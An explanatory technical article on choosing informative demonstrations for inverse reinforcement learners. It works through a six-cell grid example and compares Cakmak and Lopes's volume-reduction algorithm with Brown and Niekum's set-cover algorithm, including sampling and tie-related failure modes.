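# Greedy algorithms for choosing informative demonstrations for inverse reinforcement learners

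## What a demonstration tells a learner about the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function, the rule that scores how good each situation is, from the agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. The inverse approach is useful because people can often do a task well without being able to state how they weigh its parts. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving, where a driver balances speed, following distance, lane choice and distance from pedestrians. They wrote that they could both drive competently, but that neither could confidently write down a reward function for driving well.

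Some demonstrations reveal much more about the reward than others. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, give the example of a teacher who wants an agent to prefer shaded roads on its way to a target, and who can start the demonstration at any of three places. From one start, the route along the shaded road clearly shows this preference. From another, the route reveals only a preference about road length, and from the third it reveals nothing.

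A teacher who knows the reward can use these differences to choose a few informative demonstrations. This is a machine teaching problem, in which the aim is to find the smallest training set that teaches a given learner a given result. Cakmak and Lopes proposed an algorithm that repeatedly adds the demonstration that most shrinks the estimated volume of rewards still possible. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed one that adds demonstrations until they cover every non-redundant constraint on the reward. Both algorithms use the same, mostly geometric account of what a learner can infer from a demonstration.

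### From a chosen action to a constraint on the reward

The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected discounted total reward. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

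Both algorithms assume that the reward is linear in features of the state. A function φ maps each state to k numbers, such as indicators for the kind of terrain, and the reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), where w is a vector of k feature weights. The learner knows the features and the dynamics of the environment, so it only has to infer w. Brown and Niekum point out that assuming linearity loses little generality, since the features can be nonlinear functions of the state.

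If rewards are linear in the features, so are sums of rewards. Let μ(s,a) be the expected feature counts, also called successor features, which are the discounted sum of features the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Then Q(s,a) = w·μ(s,a), which separates the reward weights w from everything that depends on the dynamics.

Now suppose the learner sees the teacher take action a in state s. If the teacher acts optimally, a must be at least as good as every alternative b, so Q(s,a) ≥ Q(s,b). Substituting the feature counts gives

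w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0.

The vector in brackets is fixed, so the inequality is linear in the unknown w. The weight vectors that satisfy it form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Each observed state-action pair gives one such constraint for every alternative action.

Each constraint comes from comparing the teacher's action with a single different action, after which the agent goes back to following the teacher's policy (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). In the paper's example, a delivery robot takes two extra steps to go around a patch of mud. A learner can infer that the penalty for crossing the mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. If the robot elsewhere drives straight through mud when it could have taken a four-step detour, the learner can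 also infer that the mud penalty is no larger than the penalty for four steps.

The consistent region is the set of weight vectors that satisfy every constraint implied by the demonstrations so far. It is an intersection of half-spaces, so a new demonstration either shrinks it or leaves it unchanged. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, prove a version of this for teachers who fall short of optimal by at most a stated margin.

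The region stops shrinking once the learner has seen what the teacher does everywhere. What remains is the behavioral equivalence class (BEC) of the teacher's policy, the set of all weight vectors under which that policy is optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first characterised this set. For a finite MDP their condition has a compact matrix form:

(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

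Here R lists the reward of each state, T_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and T_a holds those for always taking action a. The product (I − γT_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the policy, so the inequality requires the next state to be worth at least as much, on average, after the teacher's action as after a. Checking one-action deviations is enough, because a policy is optimal if no single change of action improves it in any state. When two actions tie for best, each must be at least as good as the other, so the two inequalities together form an equation.

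Many of the inequalities that define a BEC are usually redundant. An inequality is redundant if the others imply it, so that removing it would not enlarge the region. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses Brown and Niekum's definition of the BEC and extends it to other kinds of feedback.

### A grid of six cells

Brown and Niekum's appendix has an example small enough to work by hand. The grid has two rows and three columns. The agent can move up, down, left or right, every move succeeds, and a move off the edge leaves the agent where it was. The task ends when the agent reaches the top-left cell, whose reward it collects once. The top-middle cell is grey, with weight w0 for white and w1 for grey, and all the other cells, including the terminal one, are white. The discount factor is 0.9. The teacher's policy is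 as follows:

| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | white, terminal | grey, move left | white, move down |
| Bottom row | white, move up | white, move left | white, move left |

From the top-right cell, the short way to the terminal cell goes left through the grey cell, but the teacher goes down and around through white cells only. Counting the start and the terminal cell, the long way visits five white cells, so its discounted counts are 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 = 4.0951 for white and 0 for grey. The short way's counts are 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 for white and 0.9 for grey. Subtracting the short way's counts from the long way's gives (2.2851, −0.9), so the learner can infer that 2.2851·w0 − 0.9·w1 ≥ 0, or w1 ≤ 2.539·w0.

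There are five cells in which the teacher acts and three alternatives in each, which makes fifteen comparisons. They produce only four distinct constraints.

| Cell | Teacher's action | Alternative | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | down | left, through grey | w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 |
| Bottom middle | left | up, through grey | w1 ≤ w0 |
| Top middle (grey) | left | up, staying in grey for a step | w1 ≤ 0.1·w0 |
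| All five | as above | the other twelve alternatives | w0 ≤ 0 |

The constraint w0 ≤ 0 appears so often because those twelve alternatives all delay the end of the task by spending more time on white cells. If white cells had a positive reward, the agent would gain by wandering and never finishing. Once w0 is zero or negative, w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 already implies both w1 ≤ w0 and w1 ≤ 0.1·w0. That leaves two non-redundant constraints, w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539·w0, the same two that Brown and Niekum report for the whole policy. A grey cell therefore has to be at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one. It could be any amount worse, because this teacher never needs to cross grey to avoid a long detour.

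A demonstration that starts in the bottom-middle cell, goes left, and then goes up to the terminal cell shows the learner that the teacher passed up a route through grey that was exactly as long as the white one. That supports w1 ≤ w0, and the other comparisons along the way give w0 ≤ 0. The trajectory doesn't show how large a detour the teacher would accept. A demonstration from the top-right cell also passes through the bottom-middle cell, but it begins with the choice to take a longer route. Its consistent region is therefore the full BEC, so this single trajectory gives the learner as much information about the reward as the entire policy.

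The gap between the two regions can affect behaviour. Suppose the true weights are (−1, −4), and a learner who has seen only the bottom-middle demonstration settles on (−1, −2), which fits that demonstration. Under the learner's weights, the route through grey from the top-right cell has a return of −3.61 and the long way has a return of −4.10, so the learner cuts through the grey cell. Under the true weights, the route through grey has a return of −5.41, while the long way's is still −4.10. The learner therefore loses about 1.31 every time it starts there, or 0.26 on average if all five non-terminal cells are equally likely starts. In the other four cells it acts as the teacher would.

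The half-space rule assumes that the learner knows something about the teacher's later behaviour, and this assumption matters more for shorter demonstrations. Under the rule, the single state-action pair "top right, go down" is enough to yield both non-redundant constraints. But the feature counts in that calculation assume that the agent then follows the teacher's policy to the terminal cell, and a learner who has seen one move does not know that it will. The weights (1, 0), which reward white cells but not grey ones, also explain the move, because an agent with those weights would go down to stay on white cells forever. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) defines what a trajectory rules out more literally, keeping every reward for which some optimal policy agrees with the trajectory in the states it visits, whatever that policy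 does elsewhere. In the six-cell grid, this set matches the half-space region for the complete trajectory from the top-right cell, which ends in the terminal cell and so excludes (1, 0). For the isolated pair, the set is larger because it still includes (1, 0).

### The selection problem

No set of demonstrations can enable the learner to recover the true w, for three reasons that Amin and Singh distinguish. First, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is compatible with any behaviour. Second, multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. (In their setting, so does adding a constant to every state's reward. In the six-cell grid, adding a constant can change the optimal behaviour, because the task ends and longer routes would collect the constant more often.) Third, two substantively different rewards can still make the same behaviour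 optimal in a given environment. In the grid, (−1, −3) and (−1, −300) penalise grey cells very differently, yet the optimal policy is the same for both.

More data of the same kind does not resolve the ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that it persists even when the learner knows the teacher's policy exactly. Researchers handle the degenerate cases by convention. Lee and colleagues, for instance, require w to have length 1, which fixes the scale and excludes the zero vector. Kim and colleagues observe that without a rule of this kind, a solver may well return a constant reward, which cannot separate good behaviour from bad.

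So the teacher aims at a set of rewards, any of which would lead the learner to behave well. Abbeel and Ng had already taken this view of learning from demonstrations: their algorithm matches the expert's feature counts, and hence performs about as well as the expert, without necessarily recovering the expert's reward. Brown and Niekum measure success by policy loss, the return that the learner gives up, under the true reward, by acting on the reward it inferred:

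Loss(w*, ŵ) = w*·(μ(π*) − μ(π̂)).

In this formula, w* is the true weight vector and ŵ is the learner's estimate. The policies π* and π̂ are optimal for w* and ŵ respectively, and μ(π) is the expected discounted feature count from following π from the usual starting states. The selection problem is to find the smallest set of demonstrations D for which Loss(w*, ŵ) ≤ ε, where ŵ is what the learner's algorithm infers from D. The tolerance ε is zero for exact teaching and positive for approximate teaching. Brown and Niekum allow the size of D to be counted in either state-action pairs or trajectories. The choice affects comparisons of totals, since the single trajectory from the top-right cell of the grid contains four state-action pairs.

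The BEC is the target for exact teaching. Brown and Niekum state that any weight vector in the BEC gives zero policy loss, provided its reward is not constant across states. If the demonstrations shrink the consistent region to the BEC, it should not matter which of the remaining rewards the learner picks. The claim holds in the interior of the grid's BEC, where the teacher's action is strictly better than every alternative, but it can fail on the boundary, depending on how the learner breaks ties. The vector (0, −1) satisfies both of the grid's constraints and is not constant, but it gives white cells zero reward. Wandering among them forever is then as optimal as heading for the terminal cell, and under true weights of (−1, −4) that wandering incurs a loss.

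Some learners can behave well without matching the BEC. A learner with a looser region may happen to guess a weight vector inside the BEC, and it will then behave just as well after fewer demonstrations. A teacher who doesn't want to rely on luck still has reason to tighten the region. However, the target holds only for the environment in which the teacher demonstrates. Lazzati and Metelli note that rewards which explain the same behaviour in one environment can induce different policies in another.

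Searching directly for the smallest set of demonstrations quickly becomes infeasible, because it means checking every subset of the candidates, and n candidates have 2ⁿ subsets. The six-cell grid has five starting cells and only 32 subsets, but a nine-by-nine grid with one candidate demonstration per cell has 2⁸¹, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. In the selection problem as Brown and Niekum pose it, each subset also requires a run of inverse reinforcement learning to find out what the learner would infer.

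Both algorithms therefore choose greedily. A greedy algorithm starts with an empty set, scores every candidate by how much it would add to the current set, takes the best one, and repeats until it meets a stopping rule. Choosing ten demonstrations from 81 candidates this way requires computing at most 765 scores. Because the algorithm never reconsiders an earlier pick, it may keep a demonstration that later ones make unnecessary, so the final set can be larger than the smallest possible one. How much larger depends on the score, including whether it counts the volume removed or the constraints covered.

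## Choosing demonstrations by shrinking the volume of possible rewards

Cakmak and Lopes score a set of demonstrations by how much of the space of feature weights is consistent with it. Their volume reduction method, which Brown and Niekum call Uncertainty Volume Minimization (UVM), counts a whole trajectory as one demonstration and pools the state-action pairs from every chosen trajectory into a single set D.

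### Counting the weight vectors that survive

A consistent region has no finite volume, because multiplying a weight vector by a positive number never takes it out of the region. Cakmak and Lopes therefore restrict the weights to a cube in which each weight lies between −M and M. They draw N weight vectors uniformly from the cube and count how many satisfy every constraint from D. If C(D) is the consistent region, the score is

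G(D) = (number of sampled vectors in C(D)) / N,

which estimates the share of the cube that survives. Their paper puts a minus sign in front, so that a better set has a higher score and the stopping threshold is a negative number. Brown and Niekum drop the sign, so that lower is better.

The bound M has no effect on the score if it is the same for every weight, although Cakmak and Lopes write that it should give the reward a meaningful scale. Every constraint boundary passes through the origin, so doubling M multiplies the volume of the cube and the volume of the surviving part by the same factor. The range [−1,1], which Brown and Niekum use for each weight, therefore gives the same score as any other shared bound.

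The algorithm runs as follows, with G in its positive form:

1. Compute the teacher's optimal policy from the true weights, and start with D empty.
2. For each possible start state, compute the expected value of G if the teacher adds a trajectory from that state. Choose the state with the lowest expected value.
3. Generate K trajectories from the chosen state, and pick the one that gives the lowest G.
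4. Add that trajectory to D if it lowers G. Go back to step 2 until G falls below a threshold ε.

Generating several trajectories only matters if the teacher's policy is stochastic. Cakmak and Lopes assume that a stochastic teacher chooses with equal probability among all the optimal actions in a state, so the same start state can lead to different trajectories when several actions are optimal. If each action has only one possible outcome, a deterministic teacher produces one trajectory from each start state, and the algorithm can score it directly.

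Choosing the start before the trajectory can miss the best trajectory. Suppose every trajectory from start A would remove half of the current region, while half of the trajectories from start B would remove 80% of it and the rest would remove nothing. The expected reduction is 50% from A and 40% from B, so the algorithm chooses A, even though a few samples from B would probably have included a trajectory that removes 80%. The version that Brown and Niekum wrote for their comparison avoids this by generating K trajectories from every start and choosing the best one overall.

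Neither version has to run an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to score a candidate. The teacher computes the expected feature counts once, and checking each constraint then takes one dot product per sampled vector. Cakmak and Lopes also give a 1 − 1/e guarantee for the greedy procedure, based on the diminishing returns from added demonstrations.

### The six-cell grid, scored

The six-cell grid has two weights, w0 for white cells and w1 for grey, so the cube is a square with an area of 4. Simple geometry gives the exact share of this area that remains after each of the five possible demonstrations.

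| Start of the trajectory | Non-redundant constraints it yields | Area left | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | w0 ≤ 0 | 2 | 50% |
| Top middle (grey) | w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 0.1·w0 | 0.95 | 23.75% |
| Bottom middle | w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ w0 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Bottom right | w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ w0 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Top right | w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 | 0.197 | 4.9% |

For the bottom-middle start, the surviving region is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, −1). Its base and height are both 1, so its area is 0.5. For the top-right start, the boundary is steeper and reaches the bottom edge of the square at w0 = −0.394. The surviving region is then a triangle with a base of 0.394, a height of 1 and an area of 0.197.

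A sample of 1,000 random points is enough to find the best start here. About 125 should land in the bottom-middle region and 49 in the top-right one, with standard deviations of roughly 10 and 7, so the algorithm would almost certainly choose the top-right start first. No other start can then lower the score, because the top-right region already equals the BEC.

The bottom-left start leaves exactly half of the square, as would any other single constraint. A boundary through the origin always cuts the cube into two equal halves, since for every vector w on one side, −w is on the other. Demonstrations therefore differ in how their constraints combine with each other and with those already in D.

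### Four navigation tasks

Cakmak and Lopes tried the algorithm on two small maps with obstacles. Each open square has exactly one of three features, and each map has two tasks, which differ only in the weights. On the first map, the agent walks over light and dark grey terrain to a corner marked with a star. On the second, the terrain is all light grey, and the agent can finish at either a star or a diamond. Cakmak's doctoral thesis, *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (2012), includes this work, lists the weights, and shows the chosen trajectories.

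| Task | True weights | What the teacher does | Trajectories chosen | Share of the cube left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | star 2, light −1, dark −1 | takes the shortest path | 1 | 16% |
| 2 | star 2, light −1, dark −10 | accepts long detours to avoid dark terrain | 1 | 0.06% |
| 3 | star 1, diamond 1, light −1 | goes to the nearer goal | 2 | 3.5% |
| 4 | star 1, diamond 2, light −1 | sometimes passes up a nearer star for the diamond | 2 | 2.7% |

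They compared these choices with trajectories from randomly chosen starts. Every trajectory in both groups followed the optimal policy, so the comparison isolates the choice of start. On average, random starts needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to reach similar performance in Tasks 1 and 2, and about 8 times as many in Tasks 3 and 4. The smaller ratio doesn't mean that random starts worked better in Tasks 3 and 4, because the algorithm used two trajectories there and only one in Tasks 1 and 2, so random starts needed about 16 trajectories in every task.

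Cakmak and Lopes measured performance in two ways. The first was G itself, on which the algorithm should do well because it chooses demonstrations to improve it. For the second, which is better evidence that the demonstrations help, they trained a learner with a gradient-based form of inverse reinforcement learning and checked how often its actions agreed with the teacher's policy. By this measure too, the learner learned faster from the chosen demonstrations in all four tasks. But agreement on actions is only a rough guide to policy loss, since one wrong action may reduce the learner's reward very little and another a great deal. The experiment used only three features and two maps, so it also gives little idea of how well the method would work on larger problems.

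### Why the best starts lie between two good routes

In all four tasks, the algorithm chose starting squares from which two routes were nearly equal in value. In Task 1, where both terrains carry the same penalty, it chose the farthest square from which both routes to the star are equally long. In Task 2, it chose a square where the light route's extra length nearly offsets the dark route's extra penalty. Cakmak and Lopes note that the Task 1 start would be less informative in Task 2, because a learner could explain the resulting path by assuming that both terrains carry the same penalty.

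The half-space constraint explains the pattern. Let d be the feature counts of the teacher's route minus those of the alternative. The learner infers that w·d ≥ 0, and the two routes are equally good for weights on the boundary of that half-space. Under the true weights w*, the teacher's route is better by w*·d. If this gap is small relative to the length of d, the true weights lie close to the boundary, and the constraint excludes wrong weight vectors close to the true ones. If the alternative is obviously bad, the boundary lies far from the true weights, and many wrong vectors remain between it and the true weights.

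The six-cell grid follows the same order. Under true weights of (−1, −4), the teacher's route from the top-right cell beats the route through grey by 1.31. From the bottom-middle cell the gap is 2.70. In the grey cell, the teacher's route beats waiting there for a step by 3.51. Dividing each gap by the length of its d gives the distance from the true weights to the boundary: 0.54, 2.12 and 3.88. The demonstration with the closest boundary leaves the smallest region (4.9%), and the one with the farthest boundary leaves the largest of the three (23.75%).

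One close decision bounds a trade-off on only one side, which is why Tasks 3 and 4 needed a second trajectory. If the learner sees the teacher walk to the star in Task 3, the star may be attractive, or the diamond may be something to avoid. A second trajectory, from a start slightly nearer the diamond, rules out the latter explanation. Together the two trajectories bound the relative value of the goals from above and below. In Task 4 the balance point has to lie nearer the star, because the agent will walk farther for the more valuable diamond. (Cakmak and Lopes write that it shifts towards the goal with the higher reward, which seems to be a slip.)

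### A threshold on volume does not limit policy loss

A teacher cares about how well the learner will act, but the stopping rule only checks how much of the cube is left. Brown and Niekum point out that the threshold ε therefore needs careful tuning for every MDP. If ε is too high, the algorithm stops before the learner knows enough, and if it is too low, the algorithm never stops, because step 4 adds only trajectories that lower G and the loop keeps running even when none can.

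Suitable thresholds can differ widely between tasks, as the four navigation tasks show. The demonstration chosen for Task 1 leaves 16% of the cube, while the one chosen for Task 2 leaves 0.06%. A threshold loose enough to accept the Task 1 demonstration would also accept sets in Task 2 that leave far more of the cube than the algorithm's choice. Tightening it to suit Task 2 would rule out the single demonstration that Cakmak and Lopes report as sufficient for Task 1.

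The same region can be safe in one environment and unsafe in another. If the discount factor in the six-cell grid is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the top-right demonstration gives the constraint w1 ≤ 1.375·w0, and the surviving region is 9.1% of the square. This is the full BEC for that discount factor, so a learner with any weights inside it will copy the teacher. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same region contains weights such as (−1, −2), under which the learner cuts through the grey cell. The region would meet a 10% threshold in both cases, and a 5% threshold could never be met when the discount factor is 0.5.

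The units of the features also affect volume. Suppose a designer records grey cells with a feature value of 2 instead of 1. Halving the grey weight then gives the same rewards as before, so the teacher's policy and every policy loss stay the same. But the BEC now takes up 9.8% of the square instead of 4.9%, so a threshold that worked for the first encoding can fail for the second.

In their own experiments, Brown and Niekum remove the threshold and stop when no candidate lowers G. This rule works well in the six-cell grid, where it stops after the top-right demonstration regardless of the discount factor or the units, provided the sample is large enough to show the differences between regions.

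### Regions too small for the sample to detect

N random points cannot be used to measure a region much smaller than 1/N of the cube, because most samples of that size will miss it entirely. If a region takes up a share p of the cube, the chance that all N points miss it is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−Np). For the 0.06% left in Task 2, a sample of 1,000 points has a 55% chance of missing the region. Estimating that share with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 167,000 points. When all N points miss, a teacher can conclude with 95% confidence only that the region takes up less than about 3/N of the cube.

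A score of zero makes the algorithm stop too early. If the demonstrations so far have cut the region to a millionth of the cube, there is a 90% chance that none of 100,000 sampled points lies in it. Every candidate then scores zero, so none improves on the current set, and the algorithm returns too few demonstrations even if the next one would have halved the region. A score of zero would also satisfy any positive threshold. The choice between candidates becomes unreliable even earlier, when too few points survive to distinguish a demonstration that removes a third of the region from one that removes half.

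Calculating the volume exactly, instead of estimating it from a sample, is practical only when there are few features. Brown and Niekum note that exact volume computation is #P-hard, which means nobody expects a fast general algorithm for it. They also note that simple random sampling is known to fail in high dimensions. The sample needed for a given accuracy can grow very quickly with the number of features.

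A tiny volume also doesn't guarantee that the remaining rewards lead to similar behaviour. A long, thin region can have very little volume and still contain weight vectors that differ greatly on one feature. The extreme case is a region with no thickness, which a teacher can produce by demonstrating a tie.

### When a tie brings the volume to zero

If the teacher demonstrates two tied actions, a and b, from the same state, their constraints combine into the equation

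w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) = 0.

With k features, this equation confines the weights to a flat set of k − 1 dimensions if the two actions have different expected feature counts. (If the counts are the same, the equation reduces to 0 = 0 and doesn't constrain the weights.) The flat set has zero volume within the cube, so random points land on it with probability zero. G therefore falls to zero and the algorithm stops.

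With two features, this may be harmless. If the six-cell grid has true weights of (−1, −1), the white and grey routes from the bottom-middle cell are equally good. Demonstrating both leaves only the ray w0 = w1 ≤ 0. Every point on this ray except the zero vector is the same reward at a different scale.

Adding a third feature changes the result. Suppose the top-right cell is red, with weight w2, and the true weights are −1 for white, −1 for grey and −5 for red. The two demonstrations from the bottom-middle cell again give w0 = w1 ≤ 0. The teacher also passes through the grey cell without stepping right into the red one, which puts an upper limit on w2. Otherwise w2 is free, so a two-dimensional set of rewards remains. The volume of this set is exactly zero, as it would be if the learner knew the reward perfectly, but the learner could still settle on (−1, −1, −0.5), under which both demonstrations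 are optimal. Starting from the bottom-right cell, it would then go up through red to reach the goal, whereas the teacher would go left. Under the true weights, this mistake lowers the return by 3.6.

The greedy rule favours such pairs because, once D contains a trajectory that passes through a tie, a second trajectory that takes the other optimal action brings G to zero, and no other candidate can score lower. Brown and Niekum show this on a small grid with a starred terminal cell and several kinds of terrain. The algorithm reports no remaining uncertainty, but none of the demonstrations it returns starts in the upper-right cell. The learner has no evidence about what to do there, or about whether red cells are better or worse than grey ones.

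The preference for close decisions makes this fault worse. The most informative starts are near points where two routes are equally good, and the start chosen in Task 1 is exactly at such a point. The two terrains have the same cost in that task and the routes are equally long, so a second trajectory along the other route would give the learner an equation and reduce the estimated volume to zero. The equation would be useful there because the terrain costs really are equal. But the teacher cannot tell from zero volume alone whether anything remains to be taught.

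### Sampling from inside the region

Brown and Niekum consider hit-and-run sampling as one remedy. It generates points inside a region directly, instead of drawing random points and keeping those that fall inside. It starts at a point in the interior, draws a line through it in a random direction, and moves to a random position on the part of the line inside the region. It then repeats these steps from the new point. After enough steps, the positions are spread almost uniformly over the region.

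Hit-and-run sampling would largely solve the resolution problem. To compare candidates, the algorithm only needs to know what fraction of the current region each would leave, and every sampled point helps to estimate that fraction. In the two-colour grid, for instance, if the teacher has already given the bottom-middle demonstration, the top-right one would keep 39% of the remaining region. A thousand independent points would estimate that figure with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and the error would be the same if the current region were a millionth of the cube.

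The walk must take enough steps for its points to become nearly independent of where it began. Brown and Niekum object that this requires long runs. Zhang (2026) has since improved the theory, proving in *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* that the walk comes close to uniform in about n² steps for a region of n dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. The bound assumes that the region has been rescaled to have the same spread in every direction and that the walk has a "warm" start, meaning that its starting point comes from a distribution that is not too concentrated in any part of the region. A single fixed point does not qualify, although Zhang cites an older and weaker guarantee that covers any interior point. A warm start may be easy to get in greedy teaching. If points are already spread evenly over the current region, those that remain after a new demonstration shrinks it are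 spread evenly over the smaller region, and the next walks can start from them.

Hit-and-run does not help with ties, because a flat region has no interior. A random direction from a point on a flat sheet almost certainly leads off the sheet, so the current point is the only permitted one on the line and the walk never moves. *PolytopeWalk* (Sun and Chen, 2024) describes the same failure in related samplers. A sampler that proposes five-dimensional moves will reject every proposal if the target is a two-dimensional square. The paper's software library handles this by facial reduction, which finds the directions in which the region has no thickness and rewrites the problem in fewer dimensions.

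Facial reduction could let volume reduction continue after a tie. In the three-colour grid, the algorithm could measure the area left within the plane w0 = w1 and look for demonstrations that shrink it. It would need a new way to rank candidates, because areas and volumes are not comparable. Under the current rule, any demonstration that flattens the region ranks above any that does not, no matter how large the flat region is. The stopping rule would also have to check whether a demonstration can shrink the region within its own dimensions. Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm includes neither change.

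### Showing only one of the tied actions

Brown and Niekum also suggest teaching with a deterministic policy. The teacher demonstrates only one optimal action in each state, so the learner never sees two tied actions from the same state.

That does not rule out a flat region, because two different states can produce opposite constraints. Suppose white and grey terrain give the same reward. In one state, the teacher takes a white route over an equally good grey one, which implies w1 ≤ w0. In another, it takes a grey route over an equally good white one, which implies w0 ≤ w1. The learner again ends up with w0 = w1, even though the teacher has shown only one action in each state. A simple rule such as "when actions tie, prefer up to left" could easily have this effect, since the terrain above the agent varies from place to place. A safer way to break ties is to change the true weights very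 slightly, so that routes with different feature counts no longer tie, and use the optimal policy for the altered weights. Those weights then satisfy every informative constraint strictly, so the region has an interior.

Hiding ties also withholds information about the reward. In Task 1, a learner who sees only one of the two equal routes can conclude that the other terrain is much worse, when the two are equally good. This need not cause any loss on the demonstration map, because the teacher's route is optimal either way. On another map, the same inferred weights might lead the learner to take a long detour around acceptable terrain.

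Using a deterministic policy also doesn't help when a region is too small for the sample to measure. Brown and Niekum tested volume reduction on a six-by-six grid with a deterministic teacher, using a million sampled points to estimate each volume. With ten or more features, it still consistently chose too few demonstrations.

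## Choosing demonstrations by covering the constraints that matter

Volume reduction has to estimate how much of the weight space each demonstration removes. A teacher who knows the reward can avoid this estimate by computing the BEC exactly and listing the constraints that define it. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), adds trajectories until they show the learner every constraint on this list. Finding the fewest trajectories that do this is a set cover problem, in which each trajectory covers the constraints it shows.

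The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Compute the teacher's optimal policy from the true weights.
2. Compute the expected feature counts μ(s,a) for every state and action.
3. List the half-space constraints that define the BEC, scale each one to unit length, and drop duplicates.
4. Remove the redundant constraints by linear programming, and call the remaining list U.
5. From each possible start state, generate m trajectories of up to H steps by following the policy, and work out which constraints each one shows.
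6. Pick the trajectory that shows the most uncovered constraints in U. Repeat until every constraint in U has appeared in a chosen trajectory.

Only step 1 solves a full reinforcement learning problem, and no step runs inverse reinforcement learning.

### Listing the constraints

Step 2 uses a Bellman equation, which relates a quantity in one state to the same quantity in the states that follow. Here the quantity is a vector of feature counts:

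μ(s) = φ(s) + γ·E[μ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state under the teacher's policy. The counts for any other first action a then take one more step:

μ(s,a) = φ(s) + γ·E[μ(s′) | s, a].

In the six-cell grid, the teacher can solve the first equation by working backwards from the terminal cell.

| Cell | Next cell | White count | Grey count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (terminal) | none | 1 | 0 |
| Top middle (grey) | top left | 0.9 | 1 |
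| Bottom left | top left | 1.9 | 0 |
| Bottom middle | bottom left | 2.71 | 0 |
| Bottom right | bottom middle | 3.439 | 0 |
| Top right | bottom right | 4.0951 | 0 |

Each comparison between actions is now a subtraction. In the bottom-middle cell, the teacher's move left has counts of (2.71, 0). Moving up instead gives (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.9, 1) = (1.81, 0.9). The difference is (0.9, −0.9), which represents the constraint w1 ≤ w0. This vector is called the normal of the constraint because it is perpendicular to the boundary, and it points towards the weights the constraint allows.

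The length of a normal has no effect on which weights it allows. Waiting for a step in the top-right cell gives the difference (−0.590, 0), and moving right from the bottom-left cell gives (−1.539, 0), but both mean w0 ≤ 0. Dividing each vector by its length turns both into (−1, 0), so a program can recognise them as duplicates. The fifteen comparisons in the grid reduce to four unit normals:

| Constraint | Unit normal |
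|---|---|
| w0 ≤ 0 | (−1, 0) |
| w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 | (0.930, −0.366) |
| w1 ≤ w0 | (0.707, −0.707) |
| w1 ≤ 0.1·w0 | (0.100, −0.995) |

Brown and Niekum also drop the all-zero vectors that arise when two actions have the same expected feature counts.

Rounding errors complicate the search for duplicates, since two calculations of the same direction may differ in the last decimal place. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), which uses similar constraints to test whether a robot's reward agrees with a person's, treats two normals as duplicates if their cosine distance is below 0.0001. This is an angle of about 0.8 degrees, wide enough to merge some distinct constraints. In the six-cell grid, for example, it would merge "grey is at least 2.54 times as bad as white" with "grey is at least 2.6 times as bad". If the program kept the looser one, the learner's penalty for grey could be slightly too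 small.

### Testing whether a constraint is redundant

To test a constraint with normal nᵢ, take it off the list and solve

minimise nᵢ·w, subject to nⱼ·w ≥ 0 for every other constraint j still on the list, with each weight between −1 and 1.

This is a linear program because the objective and the constraints are linear in w. If the minimum is zero, every weight vector that satisfies the other constraints also satisfies the tested one, so the tested constraint is redundant. If the minimum is negative, the solution is a weight vector that only the tested constraint excludes, so that constraint is needed.

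Brown and Niekum write the test as a maximisation and put no bounds on the weights. The bounds do not affect the result, because shrinking a vector that violates a constraint leaves it in violation. Without them, though, the minimum for every non-redundant constraint is minus infinity, because lengthening a violating vector makes the violation arbitrarily large. Khanna (2026), in *Accelerating Fourier–Motzkin elimination*, warns that some solvers report such unbounded problems as having no solution, so a program must check the solver's status as well as the value it returns.

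For the constraint w1 ≤ w0, the program minimises w0 − w1 subject to w0 ≤ 0, w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 and w1 ≤ 0.1·w0. Since w1 is at most 2.539·w0, the objective w0 − w1 is at least −1.539·w0. That is never negative, because w0 is never positive. The minimum is therefore zero, which the zero vector attains, and w1 ≤ w0 is redundant. An identity shows how the other constraints imply it:

w0 − w1 = (2.539·w0 − w1) + 1.539·(−w0).

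Both terms on the right are non-negative whenever w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 and w0 ≤ 0, so the left side is too. By Farkas' lemma, every redundant constraint is likewise a sum of non-negative multiples of the others.

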